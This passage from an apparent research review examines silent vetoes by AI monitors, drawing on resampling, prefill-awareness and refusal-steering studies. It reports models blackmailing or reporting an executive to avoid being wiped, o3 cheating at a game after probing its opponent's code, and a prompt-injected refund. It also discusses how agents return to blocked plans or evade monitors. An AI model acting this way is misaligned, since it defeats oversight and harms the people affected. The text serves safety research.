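Resampling also replaces the old step with a new one. Researchers call replacement text on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy if it would not have. Silent resampling is on-policy because the model writes the replacement itself, while substitution, in which another system supplies the action, is often off-policy.

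To compare off-policy and on-policy insertions, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, at five influential positions in each chain of reasoning. They did the same in a related scenario about whistleblowing. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or came from another model or a different run of the same model. For the on-policy version, the researchers sampled many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning. They then compared the 128 characters on either side of the insertion to see whether the model ignored it, acknowledged it or changed its plan. They repeated the test on mathematics problems in an appendix.

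| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
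| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail runs, the model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as off-policy insertions. Most of the difference came from cases where it acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan, and it changed its plan only slightly more often. The difference in final outcomes was larger, since the effects of off-policy insertions clustered around zero, while some resampled sentences eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing. Selection may explain part of that gap, because a researcher can find an expression of doubt by resampling only where the model was already prone to produce one.

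In mathematics the ordering flips, and the model ignored resampled sentences most often. The researchers suggest that a correction to a calculation depends less on context than a change of strategy does. On-policy text therefore doesn't always have more influence, and the advantage may be specific to decisions like Alex's. (Whether a model notices that a sentence isn't its own is a separate matter.)

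"Plan changed" is also a weaker result than it sounds, because the model can change its plan and keep its goal. In one run, the model was considering whether the woman Kyle is seeing might have his passcode. In a resampled sentence, it dismissed the idea as speculative, then turned to emailing the board about the strategic risks of decommissioning the model. In another run, after a handwritten sentence questioning whether this was really the right approach, the model moved from the passcode to using the affair, by reporting Kyle's behaviour so that someone would remove him before he could start the wipe. Both runs count as changes of plan, but in both the model was still trying to stop the wipe.

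A veto is less selective than these insertions. The researchers chose replacements for their meaning, while a monitor that blocks deletion will accept almost anything else, including a reworded version of the same action that it fails to recognise. The large reductions in blackmail are therefore closer to what a monitor might achieve if it could select replacements in which the agent reconsiders.

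### A hint that outlives its removal

After the sentence that expressed a plan is removed, the reasoning around it may still favor the same action. Macar and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions that included a misleading hint, such as that a professor thinks the answer is B. They found 40 questions on which the hint made a 14-billion-parameter model at least ten percentage points more likely to give the hinted answer. For each question, they picked a run in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint.

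They then deleted the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning, and had the model finish the answer 100 times. They repeated this, keeping one more sentence each time. The more of the old reasoning they kept, the more often the model arrived at the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, so no single sentence was responsible. The word "Wait", which often marks a model going back to check something, appeared 30% less often in reasoning produced with a hint.

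Something similar could happen on the server. Suppose the agent decided early to delete the archive, and that decision shaped its later work. It measured the archive carefully, called the other folders small without checking them, and never looked up who uses the archive. Even if the system discards the turn that proposed the deletion, the remaining text still makes the archive look like the natural choice, though no single sentence in it is objectionable. This extrapolates from exam questions and a fairly small model, but the mechanism requires only that a model read its own earlier text.

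Fresh reasoning can correct for some of this. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, had two small Qwen models move files while keeping track of which ones were locked. When a later event made an earlier note wrong, agents that reasoned again before acting followed the event, while agents with only their old notes responded little to it. But when the researchers supplied reasoning written for a history with one lock set differently, the agents acted on it even where their own history contradicted it.

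An agent's latest reasoning seems to override its earlier reasoning, which is another reason to resample the whole turn. However, the agents in this study had a new event to reason about, and a silent veto doesn't provide one, so the result may not carry over.

### Removing the command and removing the plan

Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, measured how much a command varies when the reasoning before it is kept and only the command is redrawn. They did this to train models to use tools better. Their models answer questions about images using a Python interpreter, web search and a zoom tool. For failed attempts, the researchers kept the reasoning before the first tool call, redrew the call 16 times, and had another model group the results by intent. The 16 calls fell into about three distinct kinds on average, and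 in roughly 30% of cases they were all of the same kind.

An agent can therefore often choose a different action when its reasoning is held fixed, but it is less clear whether it can choose a different plan. On the server, 16 redraws might produce a delete command, a script that empties the folder, and a change to the retention period, all of which would delete the archive.

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), another training method, has almost exactly the form of a single silent veto. It revisits up to four decisions in a coding agent's run, favouring uncertain ones that change files, and samples again with the original action excluded.

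Removing the plan to delete the archive, in the sense used in the blackmail experiment, takes much more than a rule that matches a command. The system would have to discard whole turns, keep checking whether the archive comes up again in later turns, and recognise the idea in whatever form it took.

### Finding where an agent made up its mind

In January 2026 Gerson and Aditya adapted the resampling method to whole actions, partly because commercial models don't let outsiders interrupt their reasoning. Their agents played a form of tic-tac-toe against a very strong opponent. An agent could give up points for a hint or cheat by tampering with the game. Gerson and Aditya estimated the effect of an action by continuing the run 20 times from just before it and 20 times from just after it.

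In runs with OpenAI's o3, an early attempt to read the opponent's source code did more than any other action to push the model towards cheating. The attempt returned only an error, so o3 learned nothing that would help it cheat. Yet o3 cheated more when the attempt stayed in the record than when the researchers resampled it.

Resampling from just before an action is nearly the same as a silent veto, except that a veto also rules out the same action on the redraw. A monitor that silently vetoed the snooping would probably have reduced the later cheating, because the failed attempt would never have entered the context. This is one of the better arguments for silent vetoes, at least early in a run. The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers resampled only four of o3's runs and found no comparable pattern in GPT-5. They suspect that whole actions are too coarse a unit, since each one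 combines reasoning with a command.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses the same kind of resampling to find which step caused a failure. For example, a customer-service agent might read a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent decides on the refund one step before it makes the refund call, so the decision caused the failure even though the call looks like the cause. Resampling an early step also resamples everything after it, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which resampling still changes the outcome, and calls it the point of commitment.

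An operator could use this to decide how far to rewind. In an invented example, the server agent goes after the archive nearly every time when redrawn from turn 5 or 6, but only 40% of the time when redrawn from turn 4. The agent committed at turn 4, so redrawing the later turns mostly wastes computing time. Shah has checked the method only on synthetic cases with known answers and on tools with no real effects.

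Overdetermination can also hide an action's effect here. Mahale (2026) points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that if earlier steps have completely fixed an action, every redraw returns the same action, so its measured effect is zero however much it matters. Mahale treats such a zero as a missing measurement and says that anyone interpreting an effect should check how often the redraw changed the action.

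Mahale also compares Shah's rule with an alternative that keeps the later random draws fixed when one step is redrawn. In a toy chain, an agent retrieves a piece of information, and a later tool call acts on it faithfully nine times in ten. Over 60 runs, Shah's rule picked the tool call every time, while the alternative picked the retrieval 52 times. Mahale considers both answers defensible, because the tool call is where the outcome became inevitable and the retrieval is where the difference came from. The retrieval is probably the more useful answer for an operator deciding how far to rewind, because redrawing the tool call would change the action only one time in ten.

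All of these methods need many reruns, which makes them hard to use for real-time monitoring. A possible shortcut is to compare the model's internal activations at the same step across a few runs. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026), more similar activations correlated with less variation in a Llama agent's behavior over the whole task, although much of the correlation arose because the runs had retrieved the same evidence. The measure also couldn't distinguish an agent that had settled on the right answer from one that was confidently wrong. On the server, it might show that the agent had made a decision, but the operator would still have to find out what the decision was.

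## Can the model tell that it was overruled, and does it treat the replacement as its own?

A silent veto leaves no trace in the context, but the model may still detect that the replacement turn doesn't fit. Suppose the server agent's reasoning was heading towards the archive, and the record then shows it compressing logs. On its next turn, the agent could return to the archive, or it could treat the compression as its own decision, give a reason for it and continue.

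Most of the evidence comes from experiments with prefill, which is text that someone else puts in the model's turn for it to continue. A resampled action should be harder for the model to detect than a prefill, because the model generated it.

### An unlikely action in familiar words

The surprise of an action with probability P is −ln P, so rare actions have high surprise. The average surprise over everything the model might do is the entropy of its distribution:

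H = −Σ P(a) ln P(a)

Both are measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A model that is certain of its next step has an entropy of zero, and one with two equally likely options has an entropy of 0.69.

In the first server example, where the agent proposed the deletion half the time, the entropy, or average surprise, was 1.09 nats. Compressing logs had a probability of 35%, so its surprise was 1.05 nats, which is close to the average and would not seem unusual. At the last step of the two-plan example, the deletion had a probability of 99% and the entropy was only 0.06 nats. The retention trick had a probability of 0.8%, so its surprise was 4.8 nats, about 80 times the average. In general, the average surprise of an accepted action is the entropy of the conditional distribution plus −ln Z, where Z is the total probability of the actions the monitor accepts. Replacements are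 therefore more surprising when the monitor blocks more of the probability.

Even then, probably only a few tokens are surprising, at the point where the new action branches off from the old one. After that, the agent continues in its usual style, whereas a passage by another author tends to be slightly unusual throughout. If the system keeps the reasoning and redraws only the action, the two can conflict, as when an argument for deleting the archive sits directly above a command that compresses logs. If the system redraws the whole turn, the reasoning and the action usually agree, and only earlier turns can contradict them.

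Sampling settings also limit how unlikely a replacement can be, because many systems drop the least likely tokens before drawing. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) asked two models yes-or-no questions about records in their context. The sampler left the false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma 4 26B and in 31 of 480 for Qwen 3.6 27B. In those cases, about a fifth of the answers were false, sometimes even though the model had ranked the true answer higher. With a sampler like this, the server agent might never draw an action with a probability of 0.8%. It would then propose the deletion on every redraw until it ran out of retries.

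### How certain a model is on its own text

*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that the entropy of chat models is three to four times lower on their own text than on other text. In one comparison, five models each read all five models' answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers, so the effect can't be explained by one model writing more predictable prose. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. It was also absent in a 70-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant.

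The effect seems to depend partly on surprise. The researchers held a context fixed, added a single token that was more or less likely, and measured the entropy of the next prediction. The results roughly followed a straight line:

ΔH/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

Here S is the surprise of the added token, H is the entropy before it, and ΔH is the change in entropy. The slope *a* was similar in every condition. The constant β was strongly negative in chat format and close to zero elsewhere, so in a chat the model became more certain even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. The researchers also found a pattern in the model's activations that tracked surprise. Pushing the activations towards the high-surprise end of that pattern raised output entropy.

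A second experiment is closer to a resampled action. When asked to "think of a food" and explain why it is interesting, the chat model chose the same food in most or all of 50 samples, while the untrained version's choices varied widely. The chat model had in effect settled on a topic before it started writing. The researchers then began its answer to this open request with "Haggis is", which the model had written when asked to describe haggis. The model's entropy over the next few hundred tokens was higher after the open request than after the haggis request, and the same was true for all seven other topics, from sports to inventions.

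These were the model's own words in a place where it hadn't planned to use them, much like a replacement action. An open request might leave more room for uncertainty anyway, although the untrained model showed the opposite pattern. A cleaner control would use a prefill about the food the model was going to choose.

So an agent may well become less certain after an unlikely replacement, and its next steps may vary more. But lower certainty doesn't indicate what the agent will do. The experiments also used short chats with models well behind the current frontier. An agent's context mixes its own words with long stretches of tool output, and Asvin G. and Lindsey don't know how the effect works in that setting.

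### Asking the model whether it meant it

The same researchers also told Llama-3.1-70B to answer a question and then report whether the start of its answer was a prefill. In the five topics where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the model assigned "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. They then replaced the model's stored computations for the open request with those for the specific one, so that its internal record of the request matched the haggis text. The probability fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth. The reverse swap made the model report its own freely written answers as prefilled in all eight topics.

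The swap still worked when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer, just before it gave its verdict. The model seems to compare the text with its earlier plan only when it has to report on the text. This comparison doesn't use the surprise pattern. When the researchers swapped only the part within the entropy and surprise representations, the verdict didn't change, and swapping the remaining part reproduced the whole effect. An agent that nobody questions could therefore become less certain without working out whether the last turn was its own.

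Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran a related test on Anthropic's Claude models. The model read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey forced its answer to be a random word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. Lindsey then reran the exchange with the activation pattern for "bread" added while the model read the sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often, and sometimes made up a reason why it had thought of bread.

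Neither adding the pattern for an unrelated word nor adding the right pattern only after the forced answer had a similar effect. These controls suggest that the model checks its output against what it was about to say. The same check could apply to a resampled action. The activations that favoured deleting the archive come from context that survives the veto, so they are still there afterwards, and an agent asked whether it had meant to compress the logs might say no.

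Researchers disagree about whether such reports amount to introspection. The dispute centres on another of Lindsey's tests, in which Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named a concept added to their activations about 20% of the time. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reported similar tests on three open models and found that the models couldn't reliably tell altered activations from an odd prompt. They may only have been detecting that something was unusual. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) likewise found that models could notice an anomaly without identifying it, and made up its content. Neither paper tested forced words, but if the finding carries over, an agent might notice that a turn was odd without being able to tell what was odd about it.

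### Noticing an insertion and acting on it

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured detection and resistance separately. They used 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way across seven rewordings, then inserted text favouring the other option. A model detected the insertion if, when asked afterwards, it said that some of its text wasn't its own. It resisted if its final position moved away from the inserted one, whether or not it noticed anything.

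The table gives approximate results for Claude Opus 4.5. The total for resistance comes from adding up the categories that the researchers report.

| Where the text went | Detected | Resisted | Resisted without detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's reasoning | 34% | 48% | 25% |
| At the start of its answer | 35% | 19% | 12% |
| As a complete earlier turn | 9% | 33% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never flagged its own unaltered text. For altered reasoning, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on altered and unaltered text) was 67.6%, and its resistance rate was 48.6%. When the model could think before answering, its balanced accuracy rose to up to 96%. Several other models detected almost no alterations.

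Across models and conditions, detection and resistance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08. Style mattered most for detection in the Claude models. Rewriting the insertion in another model's style multiplied the odds of detection by about 5 to 23, but had little consistent effect on resistance. Resistance depended mainly on whether the insertion contradicted the model's preference.

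A resampled action has few of the cues that made insertions detectable. In 97% of the altered-reasoning cases that Opus 4.5 explained, it cited an unusual structure, mainly a visible tag around the reasoning. The model itself had written the inserted text in the table, on instruction. When the researchers also gave the model five of its normal answers to imitate, detection fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%. Resistance fell too, but by less. Detection of a silently resampled turn would probably be close to these lower figures, but the model would still somewhat favour its original choice.

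On a second set of questions, about ethics and the model's own conduct, Opus 4.5 resisted altered reasoning 87% of the time, but its balanced accuracy at detecting the alterations dropped to 53%, close to chance. When it objected openly, it blamed a leading question or called the inserted text its own mistake.

### Agents reading a long record

Results from agent transcripts are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues inserted transcripts in which an agent was already doing something seriously wrong, such as copying its own weights out of a secure system. Opus 4.5 said the earlier turns weren't its own in 88% of cases. But the researchers had no comparable transcripts that Opus 4.5 had written itself, so the figure could partly reflect a tendency to disown bad behaviour.

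The researchers did have such a control for harmless tasks. On SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, Opus 4.5 told its own transcripts from others with a balanced accuracy of 80%, but it scored only 52% on ordinary chats. GPT-5.2 scored 41% on the software tasks and 74% on chats. The wording of the question also mattered. When the researchers asked Opus 4.5 to reason about possible tampering first, its software score dropped from 80% to 52%.

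Some of this apparent recognition came from other cues. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a software transcript as their own if the fix had worked. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro read a successful run by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and said, "I remember the whole thinking process." The evaluation software had also added hidden tags to messages from GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence that the messages weren't its own. Removing the tags changed Opus 4.5's attribution rate on chats by 24 percentage points. An agent might show a similar bias about a replacement action, claiming the log compression if it freed enough space and disowning it if it failed.

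Models also rarely mention a replacement unprompted. In a controlled test with 14 models, researchers replaced one assistant turn in a conversation and asked the model to continue. Fewer than 1% of each model's continuations mentioned tampering. Yet when asked to rate how suspicious a turn was, Claude Opus 4.6 rated replaced turns higher than original ones about 80% of the time. Operators therefore can't take a model's silence as evidence that it didn't notice the replacement.

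### Explaining a choice that someone else made

Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for accepting a switched decision as one's own. In the original experiments, people chose between two photographs of faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Participants noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and many explained why they preferred the face they had been handed.

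*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people and language models notice when they are told they made a choice they didn't make. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses, and on some trials the next page showed the rejected response as their choice. They failed to notice 91% of these switches. For the models, Wu left the transcript unchanged and had the user calmly misstate which response the model had chosen. Nine of 15 models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33%. In one exchange, DeepSeek-V3 called a response unhelpful and repetitive, then praised it as clear and relevant after the user said the model had chosen it.

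The models that caught the error could check the user's statement against the record. When Wu removed the reasoning from the first answer and left only the choice, four models accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six other models still caught nearly every error. After a silent veto, the record contains the replacement, so checking the record would only confirm that action. The only remaining clue may be reasoning that argues for a different action, and redrawing the whole turn removes that too.

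Shkolnikov told a model to pick one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". The model had nowhere to keep its choice, and its later answers varied from run to run. Shkolnikov then let the model draw an option at random and put it in the context. In about 99% of cases, the model's later preference followed that option, and its explanations did too.

An agent's explanation of a resampled action is therefore poor evidence of how the action came about. If asked why it compressed the logs, the server agent would probably give a sensible reason, such as that old logs are safe to compress, even if it had first proposed the deletion three times.

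### Back to the archive, or on with the logs?

A model has the most reason to continue with a replacement action when it had no firm preference to begin with. In Shkolnikov's test, all ten options were about equally good, so the model had no reason to drop the one in its record. Models also give their own answers extra weight. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model was more likely to keep an earlier answer if it could see that answer in its context. The effect disappeared when researchers said that the answer came from another model. In that case, the model changed its mind 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. A silently resampled action has no such label, so the agent would presumably treat it as its own.

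Wang and colleagues tested firmer preferences and found a stronger pull back towards the model's usual answer. In the condition most like an agent's record, where the inserted answer appeared as a complete earlier turn, Opus 4.5 returned towards its usual answer in about a third of cases and stayed with the inserted one in the rest, even though it had previously given the usual answer seven times out of seven. Resistance rose steeply with how consistently the model preferred its usual answer, while detection hardly changed. By analogy, an agent that would have deleted the archive 99% of the time should be more likely to return to deleting it than one that would have done so half the time.

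The high resistance to insertions on ethical questions is a poor guide to how an agent treats a replacement action. In those tests, the insertion was usually objectionable, and the model's training led it back to a better answer. After a veto, the problem is usually the first plan rather than the replacement, so training against harmful behaviour would tend to favour the replacement. The results for harmless preferences are a closer match for an agent that sees nothing wrong with deleting the archive.

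Both predictions can also come true in one reply. In one trial, Opus 4.5 preferred a private nook to an open-plan office, and the researchers inserted an earlier turn favouring the open-plan office. When asked for a final answer, the model returned to the nook but made up a motive for the answer it never gave: "My first answer leaned toward what sounds good socially."

An agent could continue from the replacement on most turns and still usually return to its first plan eventually. In the steering experiment by Fayyazi and colleagues, 70% of one model's prevented violations happened anyway within six further turns. If the chance of returning were the same on every turn, an 18% chance per turn would be enough to produce that total. Most of these studies measure only a single reply, which would overstate how well the replacement lasts.

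Researchers could test this without a monitor, because a veto leaves no trace in the agent's record. They could let an agent run freely, find the turns where it happened to sample an unlikely action, and compare what followed with what came after its more typical choices. If the agent tends to return to its usual plan, it should do so within a few steps of the unlikely action. If it tends to adopt whatever is in its record, the two sets of runs should remain different.

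## What do refusal-steering studies show about changing behaviour without changing judgement?

A veto stops an agent's action without changing its reasons for the action. Researchers can intervene similarly with activation steering, which alters a model's internal computations while it runs. They can make the model refuse a request it would normally grant, then check whether its assessment of the request has also changed.

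### Pushing a model towards refusal

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds a long list of numbers for that token, called an activation. To find a direction for refusal, researchers run the model on some requests that it refuses and some that it accepts, and record the activations at one layer, often at the last token before the answer. They average each group and subtract:

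r = (mean activation on refused requests) − (mean activation on accepted requests)

When the model runs, the software adds a multiple of this difference to the activation *h*:

h′ = h + αr

The number α sets the strength of the push. *AlphaSteer* (2025) gives this formula as the standard way to make a model refuse malicious requests. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) examines a version that adds the vector at every token the model writes.

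Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of a refusal direction in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They found that one such vector was enough to make chat models refuse harmless instructions.

Refusal has since turned out to be less uniform than that title suggests. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 sets of requests, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. The directions differed considerably, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused, for instance by citing a policy or asking for missing details. *On the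 Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) also reports that one direction is enough to control safety refusals, but even five directions together didn't reliably control refusals in general contexts.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared a steering direction for "I don't know" refusals with one for safety refusals. Adding either generally made models refuse prompts they would otherwise have accepted, and the effect was strongest in Llama models and weakest in Gemma models. The choice of direction also influenced the reason the models gave for refusing, so a steered model's explanation is about as unreliable as the server agent's explanation of a resampled action.

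### Refusing a request and still rating it harmless

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model that refuses a cake recipe because of an added vector has also come to treat the recipe as dangerous. "Judgement" here means only what the model's activations and answers indicate about a request.

Zhao and colleagues read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting. The most informative cases were the model's ordinary mistakes, where it had refused a harmless request or accepted a harmful one. They found that activations at the end of the instruction grouped by harmfulness, so a harmless request that the model refused still resembled other harmless requests. Activations at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model was about to refuse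 or accept the request.

This gave the researchers two directions, one for harmfulness from the first point and one for refusal from the second. In Llama 2 the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. But adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers couldn't tell them apart by refusal rates. Instead, they followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer for the cake recipe from its normal "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

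The second model would refuse to help with the cake and still answer "No" when asked whether the request is harmful, but that "No" is probably weak evidence about its judgement. "No" is also a way to refuse, so the refusal direction may favour it whatever the question. Slides by Zhao and colleagues show that the direction also produces "No" for a request about making a bomb, where the right answer is "Certainly". A push towards refusal is unlikely to have made the model judge bombs safe, so a general bias towards "No" is the more likely explanation.

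A reader of an online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* made the related point that "No" is an answer, whereas a real refusal would decline to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction works at a fairly shallow level, by triggering words that mean refusal in that context. They said that without the forced choice, a steered model might sometimes ignore the question about harm and decline. A cleaner test would ask the model to answer A or B and swap what the letters stand for between trials, so that neither answer resembled a refusal.

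The way activations grouped is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the wording of a reply, but it comes from mistakes the models made without steering. Retraining models to accept harmful instructions also had little effect on the internal signal of harm, so again the behaviour changed while the judgement mostly stayed the same.

### Models in which the judgement moves too

Other teams have found the same separation. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) report distinct directions for harm and refusal in five model families, including while the model is writing its answer, though the directions merge at some layers. In the multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), the signal for harm is strongest in the middle layers, while the change that accompanies refusal grows towards the late layers. The two are nearly at right angles throughout.

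Even when refusal and moral judgement have separate directions in a model, changing one may still affect the other. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested this by suppressing refusal and measuring accuracy on moral judgements. In OLMo-3, accuracy barely changed, from 0.75 to 0.73. In Llama-3.1, it fell from 0.75 to 0.604, whereas comparable random changes left it at about 0.747. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this to refusal drawing on a broad range of moral content in Llama but on a narrower signal of harm in OLMo. If so, intervening on refusal in Llama also disturbs its moral judgement.

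Reblitz-Richardson also repeated the question about harm. Pushing along the harmfulness direction flipped a third of replies in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In Llama-3.1 it flipped 23% at first, but none in a stricter comparison with random directions. The separation holds better in some models than in others, so nobody should assume it for a model they haven't tested.

### Why this is close to a veto

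In both cases, something outside the model's ordinary processing blocks an act without changing the assessment behind it. The steered model refuses the cake recipe although its internal signal of harm may still be low. The server agent doesn't delete the archive, but everything it has read still makes the deletion look sensible. If the assessment produces the act, the act should tend to return once the interference ends. This is consistent with Fayyazi and colleagues' finding that violations returned after a steered turn.

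Judging a request harmless is different from having a goal, because a model can rate an action as harmless and have no tendency to take it. The refusal studies therefore separate behaviour from one kind of judgement, but they don't directly measure motives. They also deal mainly with single answers in a chat.

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (October 2026) provides the closest link to agents. It describes a direction for calling tools that is organised rather like refusal. The standard prompt around a task creates a strong tendency to make a call, and a request for analysis activates features that suppress the call. This finding concerns whether the model starts a call. It remains open whether the purpose behind a particular call, such as getting rid of the archive, is equally separable from the call.

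### Returning to the question mid-answer

If steering leaves a model's task intact, the model might return to that task even while the steering continues. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that this happens occasionally. They asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards unrelated topics. In one run, they asked Llama-3.3-70B about probability while steering it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation, which still included a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics.

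Llama-3.3-70B restarted in only 7.4% of about 4,900 steered answers, and its answer improved in roughly half of those, or 3.8% of the total. Successful restarts were below 1% for Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma-2 models (2B, 9B and 27B). Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised successful restarts to 14.8%. These figures count only explicit restarts, so they miss any answer that returned to the subject without comment. Because only one model showed much resistance, the researchers can't say whether its size, architecture or training is responsible.

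McKenzie and colleagues tested what triggers a restart by giving the off-topic openings to the same model with the steering switched off. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for matched answers under steering. About 95% of its restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering. The visible text was enough to prompt a correction, so the model didn't need to detect the steering.

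A silent veto removes that cue because the agent never sees the rejected command. The replacement could prompt a correction only if it looked wrong itself, and a command to compress old logs usually doesn't look wrong.

It is harder to explain why the answers stayed on topic after a restart, since the steering was still active. The researchers scored three kinds of text written under steering, this time on relevance alone. Text with no helpful opening scored 8.7, text that followed an on-topic opening supplied by the researchers scored 30.4, and text that followed the model's own correction scored 54.5. Having relevant text to continue from therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction or from an internal process that the correction triggers.

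For an agent, this hints that a written change of mind has more effect than acceptable work alone. A silent veto leaves only the acceptable work in the agent's context, unless the resampled turn happens to include a reason for leaving the archive alone. The comparison is loose, because these models were pushed towards random topics and came back to what the user had asked for. On the server, the user asked for disk space, and an agent can return to that task by clearing either the logs or the archive.

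### What else a push towards refusal changes

A steering vector strong enough to block harmful answers usually blocks harmless ones too. *OPIUM* (2026) reports that a standard refusal vector cut Qwen2.5-7B's compliance with harmful requests from 32.5% to 14.1%, but also cut the share of benign requests it answered in full on a false-refusal test from 56.3% to 38.4%. The paper's own method raised that share to 61.3% but lost most of the safety gain, with harmful compliance at 27.5%. In *Constitutional adapters* (2026), several kinds of steering raised refusals of benign requests by 10 to 18 percentage points.

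The evidence on whether steering reduces capability is mixed. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) amplified internal features linked to refusal and found lower scores on several benchmarks, even for safe questions unrelated to refusal. *Constitutional adapters* found little or no loss in general knowledge and mathematics, but its lightweight adapters reduced scores in coding and tool calling, the skills an agent needs most. Differences in method and steering strength could explain the disagreement.

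Two broader studies suggest that side effects are normal for any kind of steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models. Side effects generally grew with steering strength, and no activation method had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also doing more damage overall.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered about 50 behaviours in each of three models and scored the effects on a list of 67. Steering one behaviour measurably changed about 22 to 33 others. The typical change was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, but random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007. Two behaviours could also have opposite effects on each other. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made answers more open about uncertainty, while steering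 towards openness about uncertainty made them less thorough. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction did not predict its effect on refusal, so comparing directions is a poor safety check.

A silent veto has none of these side effects, because it doesn't touch the model's computations.

### How far the comparison holds

Steering changes the model's probability distribution over what comes next in a given context, for as long as the software keeps adding the steering vector. After a silent veto, the model still has its usual distribution for any given context, and it recomputes its internal state from the remaining text.

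Once the steering stops and the software discards its stored computations, the two cases become much more alike because only the text remains, which can still affect the model. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that, in one reasoning model, existing reasoning counteracted steering, and reasoning written under steering preserved part of the steering's effect after it stopped. In a very small test on the model GPT-OSS, Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that described seven benign requests as harmful, and the model refused all of them. A resampled turn that argues for protecting the archive could therefore influence the agent for some time, while one that only contains a different command may have little effect.

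Like steering, a veto can change an agent's behaviour without changing its judgement. An agent that has stopped deleting the archive may still tend to treat deletion as the right step. The case for this is stronger with a veto, because a silent veto can affect the judgement only through the replacement text, whereas steering sometimes disturbs it directly, as it seems to in Llama-3.1.

The effect sizes from steering don't carry over to vetoes. An operator can raise the steering strength α until the model refuses nearly everything, and can keep steering for as long as they want. A veto completely blocks any action the monitor recognises, has no effect on those it misses, and is over by the next turn. The 3.8% of answers that recovered in Llama-3.3-70B did so under constant steering. An agent isn't being steered after a veto, so it could well return to its first plan more often than that.

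## What do agents do when they are told that an action was blocked?

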